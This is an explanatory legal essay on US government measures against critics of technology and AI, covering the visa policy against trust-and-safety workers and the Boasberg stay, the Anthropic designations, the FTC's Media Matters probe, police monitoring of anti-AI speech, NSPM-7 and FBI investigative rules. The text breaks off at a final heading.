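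The department widened the policy in December. In a cable, it told consular officers to search the work histories, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire skilled foreign workers. If officers found work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting users from abuse, they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. The press reported on the cable, and the government acknowledged but never released it.

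On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking the EU's transparency rules for online platforms. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he announced that he had barred five Europeans from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European Commissioner, had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, in 2024 that the platform could face penalties under European law.
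- Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that X had sued. The group publishes research on hate and disinformation and urges platforms and advertisers to act on it.
- Clare Melford leads the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation.
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg work at HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps people remove abusive posts about them.

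Ahmed already lived in the United States as a lawful permanent resident. Rubio had determined four days earlier that Ahmed was deportable and had not warned him. In a separate case, Ahmed obtained a temporary court order against his detention. The department said it "stands ready and willing to expand" its list.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association with about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Ahmed's and Melford's organisations both belong to it.

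### The government's objections and Boasberg's answers

The government first argued that the Coalition had no standing, because the policy did not regulate it and its members had chosen to withdraw from its work. In May, the government asked the court to dismiss the case on this ground, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026).

Boasberg found that the policy had damaged the Coalition's own operations. Noncitizen members would not put their names to its research report, and some asked it to remove them from its website. It had suspended its events in the United States and split its annual summit in two so that nobody would have to cross a border, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. An organisation cannot create standing by spending money to campaign against a policy it dislikes, but Boasberg found that the Coalition had spent this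 money to keep its existing work going. The members' fear was reasonable because the department had already acted against the leaders of two member groups, and Rubio had warned others doing similar work to "reverse course".

The government also relied on laws that keep most challenges to visa revocations and deportations out of ordinary federal trial courts. Boasberg held that those laws cover decisions about individuals. The Coalition has no visa and was challenging the policy, so an immigration court could never hear its claim.

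On the merits, the government said the policy targeted foreign censorship. Its lawyer told the court that a person with no link to a foreign government who simply advocated content moderation had "nothing to fear". Boasberg accepted that the government may respond when foreign officials use state power to suppress speech in America. The Brazilian revocations at least fit that description, and he called Breton's a closer case.

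The government could not link Ahmed, Melford, Ballon or von Hodenberg to any use of foreign state power. When Boasberg raised this, the government's lawyer said he did not have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five cases. Boasberg wrote in his opinion that the department could not advertise the cases as examples of its policy and then deny that they showed the policy's scope.

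Boasberg concluded that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, because it threatened people who wanted platforms to moderate more, while noncitizens who wanted less moderation had no comparable reason to worry. Calling the first group's work "censorship" did not make their reports and petitions unprotected. Because the Coalition was challenging the whole policy, it also had to show that the policy's unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Boasberg found that they probably were, since the cable applied to every covered applicant who had done such work, whereas the government had shown few uses against foreign officials.

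The government asked Boasberg to defer to its judgment on immigration and accept any "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for the policy. He doubted that this lenient test applied to a policy that burdened an American organisation and threatened permanent residents. He thought the policy would fail the test anyway, because disliking protected speech is not a legitimate reason.

An appeals court could disagree with parts of this reasoning. The May memorandum mentions only visas, and Boasberg had to combine it with the December cable and Ahmed's deportation to find a single policy. He had good evidence for this, since Rubio had written that the decision on Ahmed was based on "the same foreign policy objectives". But if a higher court treated the three separately, the government could defend the memorandum as a measure against foreign officials and leave Ahmed to contest his deportation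 alone.

### What the order suspends

Boasberg issued a stay, which suspends the policy while the case continues. The law that limits injunctions against deportation rules did not prevent the stay because a stay, unlike an injunction, does not order officials to do anything. The stay applies to everyone the policy covers, including people outside the Coalition.

The ruling did not restore anyone's visa or decide whether the government may exclude or deport any of the five Europeans. The State Department can still refuse or revoke visas for reasons unrelated to protected expression. Boasberg also declined to decide whether the department's threats amounted to coercion. He refused the Coalition's request for an order forbidding retaliation against participants in the lawsuit because he considered it too broad and the remaining danger too speculative, but said the Coalition could return if a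 more concrete threat appeared.

The two sides then disagreed about what the stay covered. The court ruled on 4 November that the stay included a disputed "paragraph 8", according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a case page from the Knight First Amendment Institute, one of the organisations representing the Coalition. The page lists no appeal.

### Is AI safety research close to content moderation?

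The independent researcher's work on chatbot filters is close to what the December cable describes. Anyone who publishes evidence that the filters fail probably wants the company to filter more, and an official could call that a demand for censorship. An engineer who builds such filters and needs an H-1B visa would be at even greater risk, because many companies would describe the job as trust and safety.

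The Center for Countering Digital Hate does both kinds of work. In *Fake Friend* (2025), its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and reported that ChatGPT often gave them harmful advice on subjects such as drugs and self-harm. However, the government's stated reasons for acting against Ahmed concerned social media. The government barred none of the five Europeans for AI safety research, and no AI safety researcher is publicly known to have lost a visa under the policy.

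Other safety research is much less like content moderation. Someone who tests whether a model can escape its containment or help build a weapon is not asking a platform to remove anyone's opinions, so the government would find it hard to call that work censorship of Americans. The December cable does not mention it. Research into bias falls somewhere in between, because President Trump issued an order in July 2025 against what he called "woke AI" in federal agencies. If a researcher asks a company to correct racial bias, officials could therefore regard that technical recommendation as a political opinion.

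This resemblance would also strengthen the researcher's legal position. If the State Department punished people for wanting stricter chatbot filters, Boasberg's reasoning on viewpoint discrimination would apply almost unchanged. It would apply less easily if the department refused a model tester a visa on the ground that the tester might take technical secrets abroad, because that reason does not depend on the tester's opinions.

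### The Anthropic designations

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, directly concerns speech about AI safety. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the limits.

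On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", ordered the department to designate it a supply-chain risk, and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

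The department then made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. Anthropic challenged the 10 U.S.C. 3252 designation in California, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. It challenged the 41 U.S.C. 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. The government argued that the dispute was about a contract and involved no protected speech. Lin held that Amodei's public arguments about AI safety were protected even though they concerned contract terms. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter an ordinary speaker. As evidence of motive, Lin cited the two officials' posts and a four-page memorandum that gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the justification for the designation.

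The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin noted that the limits had been in place for two years, during which the department praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret security clearance. The day after the formal designation, an official negotiating with Amodei wrote that the two sides were "very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

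The government's best evidence on causation is that Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and offered to drop the threat if the company accepted the contract. That suggests the refusal itself mattered a great deal. Lin answered that the dispute had been public for weeks by then. She also noted that the government now said it would have distrusted Anthropic whatever the contract's terms, which weakened its claim that the contract was the reason.

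Courts sometimes give the government more latitude over the speech of its employees and contractors, weighing their rights against its interest in working efficiently. Lin held that this approach did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would win even if it applied. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair process and exceeded its powers under section 3252.

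The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, partly because Anthropic had not shown "that its speech has been chilled" during the litigation, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as concluding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

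The difference comes partly from the statutes. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin did not think that word fit an American company that had openly disagreed about contract terms. Section 4713 refers to what "any person" might do, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

The two courts were also judging different actions. Lin reviewed the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which applied even to work unrelated to the military. Those measures looked much more like punishment than like a decision about what the Pentagon should buy. The case in Washington concerned only the Pentagon's purchasing, where judges are most reluctant to interfere. In April the D.C. Circuit had contrasted the company's financial losses with the danger of judges managing military AI "during an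 active military conflict".

The judges disagreed most sharply about the security risk. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and said the government had largely abandoned its claim to the contrary. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk. If that risk was enough to justify the designation, the government could more easily argue that it would have acted even without Anthropic's criticism. But the officials' posts were the same in both cases, and they are hard to reconcile with a concern only for software security.

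For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from the purchases that the section 4713 designation covers, but under Lin's ruling it cannot enforce the wider bans. The dispute also shows how much a critic's retaliation case depends on evidence of motive. A five-person watchdog group would probably have less of that evidence, since few officials will attack such a group on social media an hour after punishing it. A group that size also could not afford two lawsuits against the Pentagon.

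### The FTC's investigation of Media Matters

An investigation can punish a critic long before the government proves any wrongdoing. Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X had appeared beside extremist posts. Several large advertisers left the platform. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations into the nonprofit.

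In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sent the group a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. The FTC said it was examining whether groups had organised unlawful advertising boycotts. It asked for financial records, communications with other organisations and material from the group's litigation with X.

Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction blocking the FTC's demand. She found that the group would probably succeed in showing retaliation. Before his appointment, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had called for investigations of progressive groups that fought disinformation, and some people he later hired had publicly attacked Media Matters. The group had dropped stories about the FTC for fear of further punishment.

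The FTC argued that Media Matters sued too early. The agency's demands have no force until a court orders the recipient to comply, so the group could have objected then. This is a serious argument, because agencies could hardly investigate anyone if every recipient could sue first. Judge Sooknanan thought waiting would not help, because the demand was already discouraging the group from publishing. In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her injunction while the FTC appealed.

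Similarly, if an AI watchdog group persuaded advertisers to leave a chatbot company, the FTC could demand its correspondence with every other safety group. To rely on the Media Matters ruling, the group would need to show more than the expense of complying. It should keep officials' statements about its work, and record each report it delays and each partner who withdraws after the demand arrives. The FTC would have a much better defence if it had evidence of an unlawful agreement between competing advertisers and had sent similar demands to groups across the political spectrum.

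### Donor and member lists

Investigators often ask for names, which can harm a group even if no charge follows. The First Amendment privilege that a group can raise against a company's subpoena arose from demands by state governments. Alabama sought the NAACP's membership list while trying to expel the organisation from the state. The NAACP handed over other records but withheld its members' names, and a state court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The NAACP showed that members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence after their names became public. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Alabama's interest was not strong enough to justify demanding the list.

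Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021) extended this protection to groups that could not show such severe reprisals. California required charities to report their major donors to the state, generally those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. State officials said they needed the names to detect fraud, but they rarely used them to begin investigations. They had also accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms online.

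The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. A government that demands donors' names must have an important interest, and its demand must be narrowly tailored to that interest. California had collected names from tens of thousands of charities, but it could have waited until it had grounds to suspect a particular charity before asking for that charity's donors.

The watchdog group can therefore resist a general demand for the names of everyone who has ever supported it. Resisting a request for one donor's name would be harder if investigators had evidence that the donor had taken illegal payments through the group. The ruling did not end donor reporting to the IRS, which raises separate issues. It also would not protect donors whom the group had already named on its website, so a group that promises anonymity should decide early which names it needs to publish.

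### Borders, security and enforcement

The government's best argument in all these cases is that it must be able to make some decisions without first justifying its motives to a judge. Officials choosing whom to admit, which supplier to trust or whom to investigate often rely on secret information and predictions that a court cannot easily check. If an official's harsh words were enough to stop an investigation, a fraudulent charity could protect itself by provoking officials with public criticism.

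Courts have most readily accepted the government's stated reasons in cases about who may enter the country. In Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the professors' First Amendment rights were at stake but upheld the refusal because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, namely that Mandel had broken the conditions of an earlier visit. In Trump v. Hawaii (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries despite the President's hostile remarks about Muslims.

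Foreign critics who live abroad have the weakest claims. In June 2026 a federal appeals court let the government enforce economic sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert on the Palestinian territories, while it appealed a ruling in her favour (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Katsas wrote separately that the First Amendment does not cover the speech of foreigners outside the country. Noncitizens living in the United States have First Amendment rights, but may struggle to enforce them in time. The government sought to deport Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident, after he joined pro-Palestinian protests. In January 2026 another federal appeals court ruled that he had to raise his objections through the immigration system first.

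Prosecutors also have wide discretion. In the early 1980s, David Wayte wrote to the government that he would not register for the military draft. Officials were prosecuting only men who had reported themselves or whom others had reported, and most of those were vocal opponents of the draft. In Wayte v. United States (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the practice because the government was prosecuting the men for failing to register, not for protesting. By the same reasoning, a researcher who had broken into a company's computers could not avoid prosecution by showing that officials noticed the crime because of a critical article.

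Congress has restricted some of the government's discretion. Under immigration law, the Secretary of State generally may not exclude or deport people on foreign policy grounds because of statements that would be lawful in the United States. The Secretary can make an exception only by personally determining that the person's presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest, and must notify Congress when using the exception to keep someone out.

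The independent researcher's chances would depend heavily on how the government acted. If the State Department revoked the visa under a published policy against people who criticise chatbot filters, an American organisation that worked with the researcher could challenge the policy, as the Coalition did. If the department gave no explanation, the researcher would have to prove a hidden motive, and immigration law allows a court to review the revocation only when the revocation is the sole ground for deportation. A researcher who was abroad at the time might have no case. An American university expecting the researcher could sue in its own right, but under Mandel it would probably lose if the government gave a legitimate reason.

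## Federal monitoring of AI critics and its legal limits

The FBI and the police can read an AI critic's public statements without getting a warrant or telling the critic. Unlike someone who loses a visa, a person whose words end up in an intelligence file usually will not find out. Most public knowledge about the monitoring of AI critics comes from documents that journalists obtained in 2026. Local police and fusion centers wrote the passages that news outlets have quoted most, so the role of federal agencies is less clear.

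### The files WIRED obtained

WIRED reported on 26 May 2026 that it had obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by the FBI, DHS and fusion centers across the country. Its article, "US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows", described a growing number of reports that seemed to link hostility to AI with possible domestic terrorism. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried...*, WIRED noted that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" did not appear in any of the FBI's or DHS's public extremism reports.

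In the most widely quoted passage, analysts at the New York City Police Department's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that the "chaotic atmosphere" AI may create over the next five years could fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". Such protests would be lawful until someone turned violent. The bureau also drew attention to the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group with extreme beliefs about AI and reported links to several murders.

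Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes a fusion center in Western Pennsylvania on sabotage and espionage. The center's analysts warned that foreign states, criminal groups and extremists "may target U.S. data centers", sometimes through front companies. Several other fusion centers tracked lawful speech at town halls and budget committee meetings, where residents complained about data centers planned for their neighbourhoods.

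The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and crimes that break federal law or threaten national security, and declined to comment further. This leaves open whether the bureau keeps local reports about lawful meetings. Gizmodo and Tom's Hardware quote no passages from files written by the FBI or DHS. The passages they do quote are good evidence of what some local analysts thought, but weak evidence of what federal agents concluded or did.

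Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told WIRED that reports of suspicious activity often describe vague or innocent behaviour and let officers "see what they want to see". Police could answer that finding the rare serious threat requires reading a lot of harmless material, but that is a better reason for reading a town hall agenda than for keeping a record of who spoke.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

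The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, wrote the most detailed document on AI critics that the press has published, a bulletin that appears to date from 4 December 2025. Sledge and Biddle (2026) reported in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* that the center had sent the bulletin through the national network of fusion centers, which includes federal agencies.

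The center's analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. They had "medium confidence" in a physical or cyber threat to data centers in the region but acknowledged lacking specific information about plans to attack any of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media...* (2026).

The analysts' evidence was uneven. Unidentified people, apparently from the area, had written online about burning down data centers or visiting them with explosives. Police would be careless to ignore a post about explosives, even if most such posts are bluster. The analysts' other examples included a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. Taken literally, that indicator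 would make a noisy but lawful protest a warning sign of terrorism.

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, said such assessments were meant to provide awareness, not "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". He declined to say whether the police were still monitoring the debate. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, accused the police of demonising community opposition.

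The analysts based the bulletin partly on DHS reports drawn from public sources, but nothing published shows that the FBI or DHS opened an inquiry into any of the people whose posts the bulletin described.

### Attacks on AI companies

Officials can point to real violence. Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that on 10 April 2026 he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and tried to set fire to a related business. The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm.

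Officers also found a document titled "Your Last Warning", which allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, Local News Matters (2026) reported. Federal authorities called the attack domestic terrorism, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged with attempted murder*. In July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing in the state case, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026).

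The attack came four months after the Philadelphia bulletin and makes the analysts' general prediction more plausible. The LaSota case is weaker evidence of a danger to AI companies. The deaths linked to that group include those of a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, and none of the victims was known to work in AI.

### NSPM-7 and the attorney general's memo

The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), a memorandum known as NSPM-7, directs the Joint Terrorism Task Forces to lead a national campaign against political violence. President Trump issued it on 25 September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The task forces, which are FBI-led teams that include local police and other federal agencies, are to investigate people who commit or recruit for political violence, and the funders, officers and employees of organisations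 that "aid and abet" it.

NSPM-7 creates no new crimes, since only Congress can do that. It lists existing offences, such as arson, money laundering, solicitation of violent crime and support for terrorism, and requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". Jindia and Benavidez (2026), in *Enemies of the State*, call NSPM-7 a blueprint for suppressing dissent but accept that it gives the government no new powers. They object that it coordinates existing powers so that several agencies pursue the same people at once. The IRS is involved, including through a joint unit with the FBI.

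NSPM-7 does not mention AI. In it, the President lists "common threads" among violent activists, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender. An official could stretch "anti-capitalism" to cover a watchdog group that attacks AI companies' profits, and the Philadelphia analysts cited posts on a blog they called "anti-capitalist". But holding an opinion on that list is not an offence, and an agent still needs a possible crime to open an investigation.

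NSPM-7 also lets the attorney general recommend groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations. Congress has created a procedure for designating foreign groups, which makes it a crime to support them and lets the Treasury freeze their money, but it has created none for domestic groups. Shamsi (2025), in *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists*, calls such a designation "not a thing". The label would have no automatic legal effect on a watchdog group, though it could still scare off the group's bank and donors.

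Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, turned the memorandum into instructions on 4 December 2025. In Bondi (2025), in *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7*, she told federal law enforcement agencies to refer suspected domestic terrorism to the task forces, which are to "map the full network of culpable actors". She also ordered the FBI to:

- compile a list of groups whose acts may amount to domestic terrorism, with updates every 30 days
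- examine possible domestic terrorism from the previous five years
- publicise its tip line and improve its system for receiving photographs and video
- pay cash rewards for information that leads to the arrest of leaders of domestic terrorist organisations.

The main protection for critics is a footnote in which Bondi wrote that no investigation may be opened "based solely on activities protected by the First Amendment". The FBI could not open an investigation of a watchdog group just because it had published a harsh report on an AI company. But the word "solely" allows an investigation that also has another basis. If an anonymous caller claimed that someone on the group's staff was planning sabotage, agents could look into it, even if the caller simply disliked the group.

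Critics doubt that the footnote will restrain anyone. Schumer (2026), the Senate Democratic leader, objected that Bondi had defined the threat almost entirely by ideologies the President opposes, which "blurs the line between legitimate dissent and unlawful violence". A Lawfare analysis argues that the memo's familiar citations and disclaimers conceal a "standing program". Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump’s NSPM-7* (2026) shows that the opposition extends beyond the left. A White House spokesperson described NSPM-7 as part of a "new law enforcement strategy" aimed at people and groups engaged in organised political violence.

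The documented uses of NSPM-7 concern left-wing activists and nonprofits in general. Melinda Haas, writing on Techdirt, describes it as the legal engine behind a series of terrorism prosecutions of protesters. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a Florida fusion center called the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning legal association, the "legal representative" of antifa. Its analysts also warned about inflatable animal costumes. The center's bulletin came about a month after Trump's separate order on antifa and is a fair example of how local officers can widen a national priority. As of early December 2026, no AI safety group was publicly known to be under investigation because of NSPM-7.

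### Claims of foreign influence

Politicians have also suggested that foreign governments are behind opposition to AI. On 14 September 2026 Trump posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. The same month, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, links the warning to Trump's post. The timing makes that link plausible but doesn't prove it, and Klippenstein acknowledges that the department named no particular protests.

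Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, had asked the department in June to investigate foreign campaigns against American data centers. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits. Cotton complained that nobody in Singham's network had yet been charged under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Klippenstein says a homeland security official told him in 2025 that Singham was being scrutinized under NSPM-7. This is the closest reported link between the memorandum and opponents of AI, but it depends on one unnamed official, and Singham's network had attracted attention for years over other causes.

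Foreign governments run covert influence campaigns, and the U.S. government has good reason to look for them. But the Act covers people who act as a foreign government's agent or at its request, direction or control. A watchdog group that opposes a data center for its own reasons does not become a foreign agent merely because China also wants the project to fail. The group would face much greater legal risk if a foreign official had suggested the campaign and paid for it.

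Designating AI as critical infrastructure could also affect monitoring. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed the designation in August 2026 because almost every other critical sector now depends on AI. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that it would help companies and federal agencies exchange information on US citizens. His claim that it would serve largely to increase surveillance of critics comes from unnamed sources. Bondi's memo mentions a definition of terrorism that includes acts "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure", so attacks on data centers might fit that definition more easily after a designation, but criticism of data centers would not fit it.

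### From public posts to a full investigation

The FBI works under the attorney general's 2008 guidelines and its own longer internal manual. These rules let agents use more intrusive methods as evidence of a crime grows stronger.

| Step | What it requires | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public material | An authorised purpose, such as checking a tip | Read public posts and websites; search existing government records |
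| Assessment | An authorised purpose and a clear objective, but no facts that suggest a crime | Interview people, use informants, follow people in public, obtain some subscriber records |
| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that a federal crime or a threat to national security has occurred or may occur | Use most lawful methods, including undercover operations, but not wiretaps or searches that need a warrant |
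| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat | Use every lawful method, with a judge's approval where the law requires it |

Suppose a member of the watchdog group writes online that a planned data center "should burn". An agent who receives a tip about the post can read it along with the rest of the person's public account. To interview the person's neighbours, the FBI must open an assessment, but it needs no evidence that the person meant what they wrote. A caller's claim that the same person had bought petrol and asked about the guards' shifts would justify a preliminary investigation. Receipts and a map of the site would justify a full investigation, and might persuade a judge to issue a search warrant.

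The FBI needs more than suspicion of one member to investigate a group as a whole. Under the guidelines, it can open a full investigation into an organisation's structure and finances if specific facts reasonably indicate that the organisation may be involved in domestic terrorism or in using criminal violence for political goals. An FBI lawyer must also review any inquiry that involves political organisations, religious groups or the news media, and a senior official must approve it. These requirements slow agents down, but the FBI has still opened assessments of journalists and religious groups.

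### COINTELPRO and the rules that followed

The rules exist because the FBI once investigated political groups with hardly any limits. Between 1956 and 1971 it ran COINTELPRO, a set of covert programmes that first targeted the Communist Party and later civil rights organisations, white supremacists and opponents of the Vietnam War. Besides watching these groups, agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, urged employers to dismiss activists, and planted false rumours that members of a group were informers. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO in 1971 by stealing files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania.

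A Senate committee led by Frank Church, which investigated the FBI's COINTELPRO operations in 1975 and 1976, counted 2,370 actions that headquarters had approved. It concluded that many of the techniques would be "intolerable in a democratic society" even against violent people. It also found that the FBI had investigated the NAACP for Communist influence for more than 25 years, although an early report had found that the organisation tended to avoid Communists. The FBI mailed Martin Luther King a recording from its hidden microphones, with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

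The rules focus on the reason for opening a file because of what the Church Committee found. The FBI had often begun with a real concern, such as Soviet espionage, and then kept investigating people because of their opinions. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that required specific facts before a full domestic security investigation. The committee wanted Congress to put limits into law, but Congress never passed a general statute on the FBI's domestic investigations. Later attorneys general could therefore loosen the guidelines without a vote, as Michael Mukasey did in 2008 when he created the assessment.

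### The limits and their exceptions

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires agents to get a warrant based on probable cause before they read private messages or tap a telephone. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1972 that the warrant requirement applies to surveillance of domestic groups even when the government cites national security. In 2018 it also required a warrant to obtain a week or more of a mobile phone's location history. But reading a public post or listening at a public hearing is not a search, and the amendment usually does not protect what someone tells a colleague who turns out to be an informant. Courts have not settled how far agencies may avoid the warrant requirement by buying personal data from brokers.

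The Privacy Act is more useful against files on public speech. 5 U.S.C. 552a(e)(7) bars federal agencies from keeping records of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute expressly authorises it, the person agrees, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". Agencies rely most on the last exception. The Act also does not bind state or local fusion centers, and it does not protect organisations.

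Courts disagree about how long the law enforcement exception lasts. In 2004 the FBI wrote a threat assessment of Eric Garris and Justin Raimondo, who ran the website Antiwar.com, after the site posted a government watch list. The two men learned of the memo in 2011, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit ordered the FBI to delete it because keeping it no longer served any authorised law enforcement activity. The D.C. Circuit had ruled in 1996 that an agency may keep a record that was relevant when collected. A citizen in San Francisco can therefore challenge the keeping of an old file on grounds that a court in Washington would probably reject.

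Fusion centers are subject to a different rule, 28 CFR Part 23, which the Justice Department issued in 1980 for shared criminal intelligence systems that receive certain federal funds. Such a system may hold information about a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. It may record the political views or activities of a person or group only if that information relates directly to criminal conduct and the person or group is reasonably suspected of involvement. Officials must review each entry and remove it within five years unless they can justify keeping it. Unlike the Privacy Act, Part 23 protects organisations as well as individuals.

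The rule has a large exception because it covers criminal intelligence files, not every document a fusion center produces. Officials handle tips and reports of suspicious activity under a looser standard, which requires that behaviour be "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or other crime. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to that standard by people described in such reports, including a photographer who had taken pictures of a painted gas tank. A general bulletin like Philadelphia's, which names no suspect, may also fall outside the rule.

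The FBI's guidelines forbid agents to collect information on Americans "solely for the purpose of monitoring" First Amendment activity. As in Bondi's footnote, there is an exception if the agent has a second purpose, such as protecting a data center from arson. The agent may then record what people say at a protest if it is relevant to that purpose. New York's police follow tighter rules because of a lawsuit that activists brought in 1971. Officers may attend public events, but may generally keep what they learn only if it relates to possible unlawful activity. The New York bureau's general forecast about AI protests could comply with this rule, but a list of speakers at a peaceful protest probably would not.

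### Why critics struggle to enforce the limits

People can enforce these rules only after learning that a file on them exists, and agencies have no general duty to tell them. The FBI can exempt its investigative files from the part of the Privacy Act that lets people see their own records. The ban on records of First Amendment activity still applies to those files, but the people it protects often cannot check whether the FBI is complying. The government can also refuse to disclose evidence in court by arguing that disclosure would harm national security.

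Critics who sue over federal monitoring must also establish standing. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), political activists challenged an Army programme that had collected information on civilian protests, much of it from public meetings and newspapers. They argued that the programme's existence discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough without a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm. The dissenters thought that the surveillance's targets already had a real dispute with the Army.

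Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013) made suits over secret surveillance harder still. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who regularly spoke to people the government was likely to watch challenged a law that allowed it to collect foreigners' communications. Some had paid to travel abroad to avoid using the telephone. Again by five votes to four, the Court held that future harm must be "certainly impending" and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid harm they only suspect. The plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications, because the surveillance was secret.

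The rulings spare courts from supervising every intelligence programme that someone dislikes, but they also mean that a secret programme can escape review even if it is unlawful. Just over three months after Clapper, the press published an order, leaked by Edward Snowden, showing that the government was collecting the telephone records of Verizon's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that it had standing and that the collection was illegal. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research also had public evidence to rely on in its visa case, because the State Department had announced whom it was punishing.

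Plaintiffs can overcome Laird if they show a concrete injury. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit let churches sue over immigration agents' secret recordings of their services, because worshippers had stayed away after learning of them. In 2015 another appeals court let Muslims in New Jersey sue New York City over police surveillance that they said had singled them out for their religion. The court counted the unequal treatment itself as an injury. Reporters had published the police documents, so those plaintiffs could describe what had happened to them.

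### A report on a public hearing

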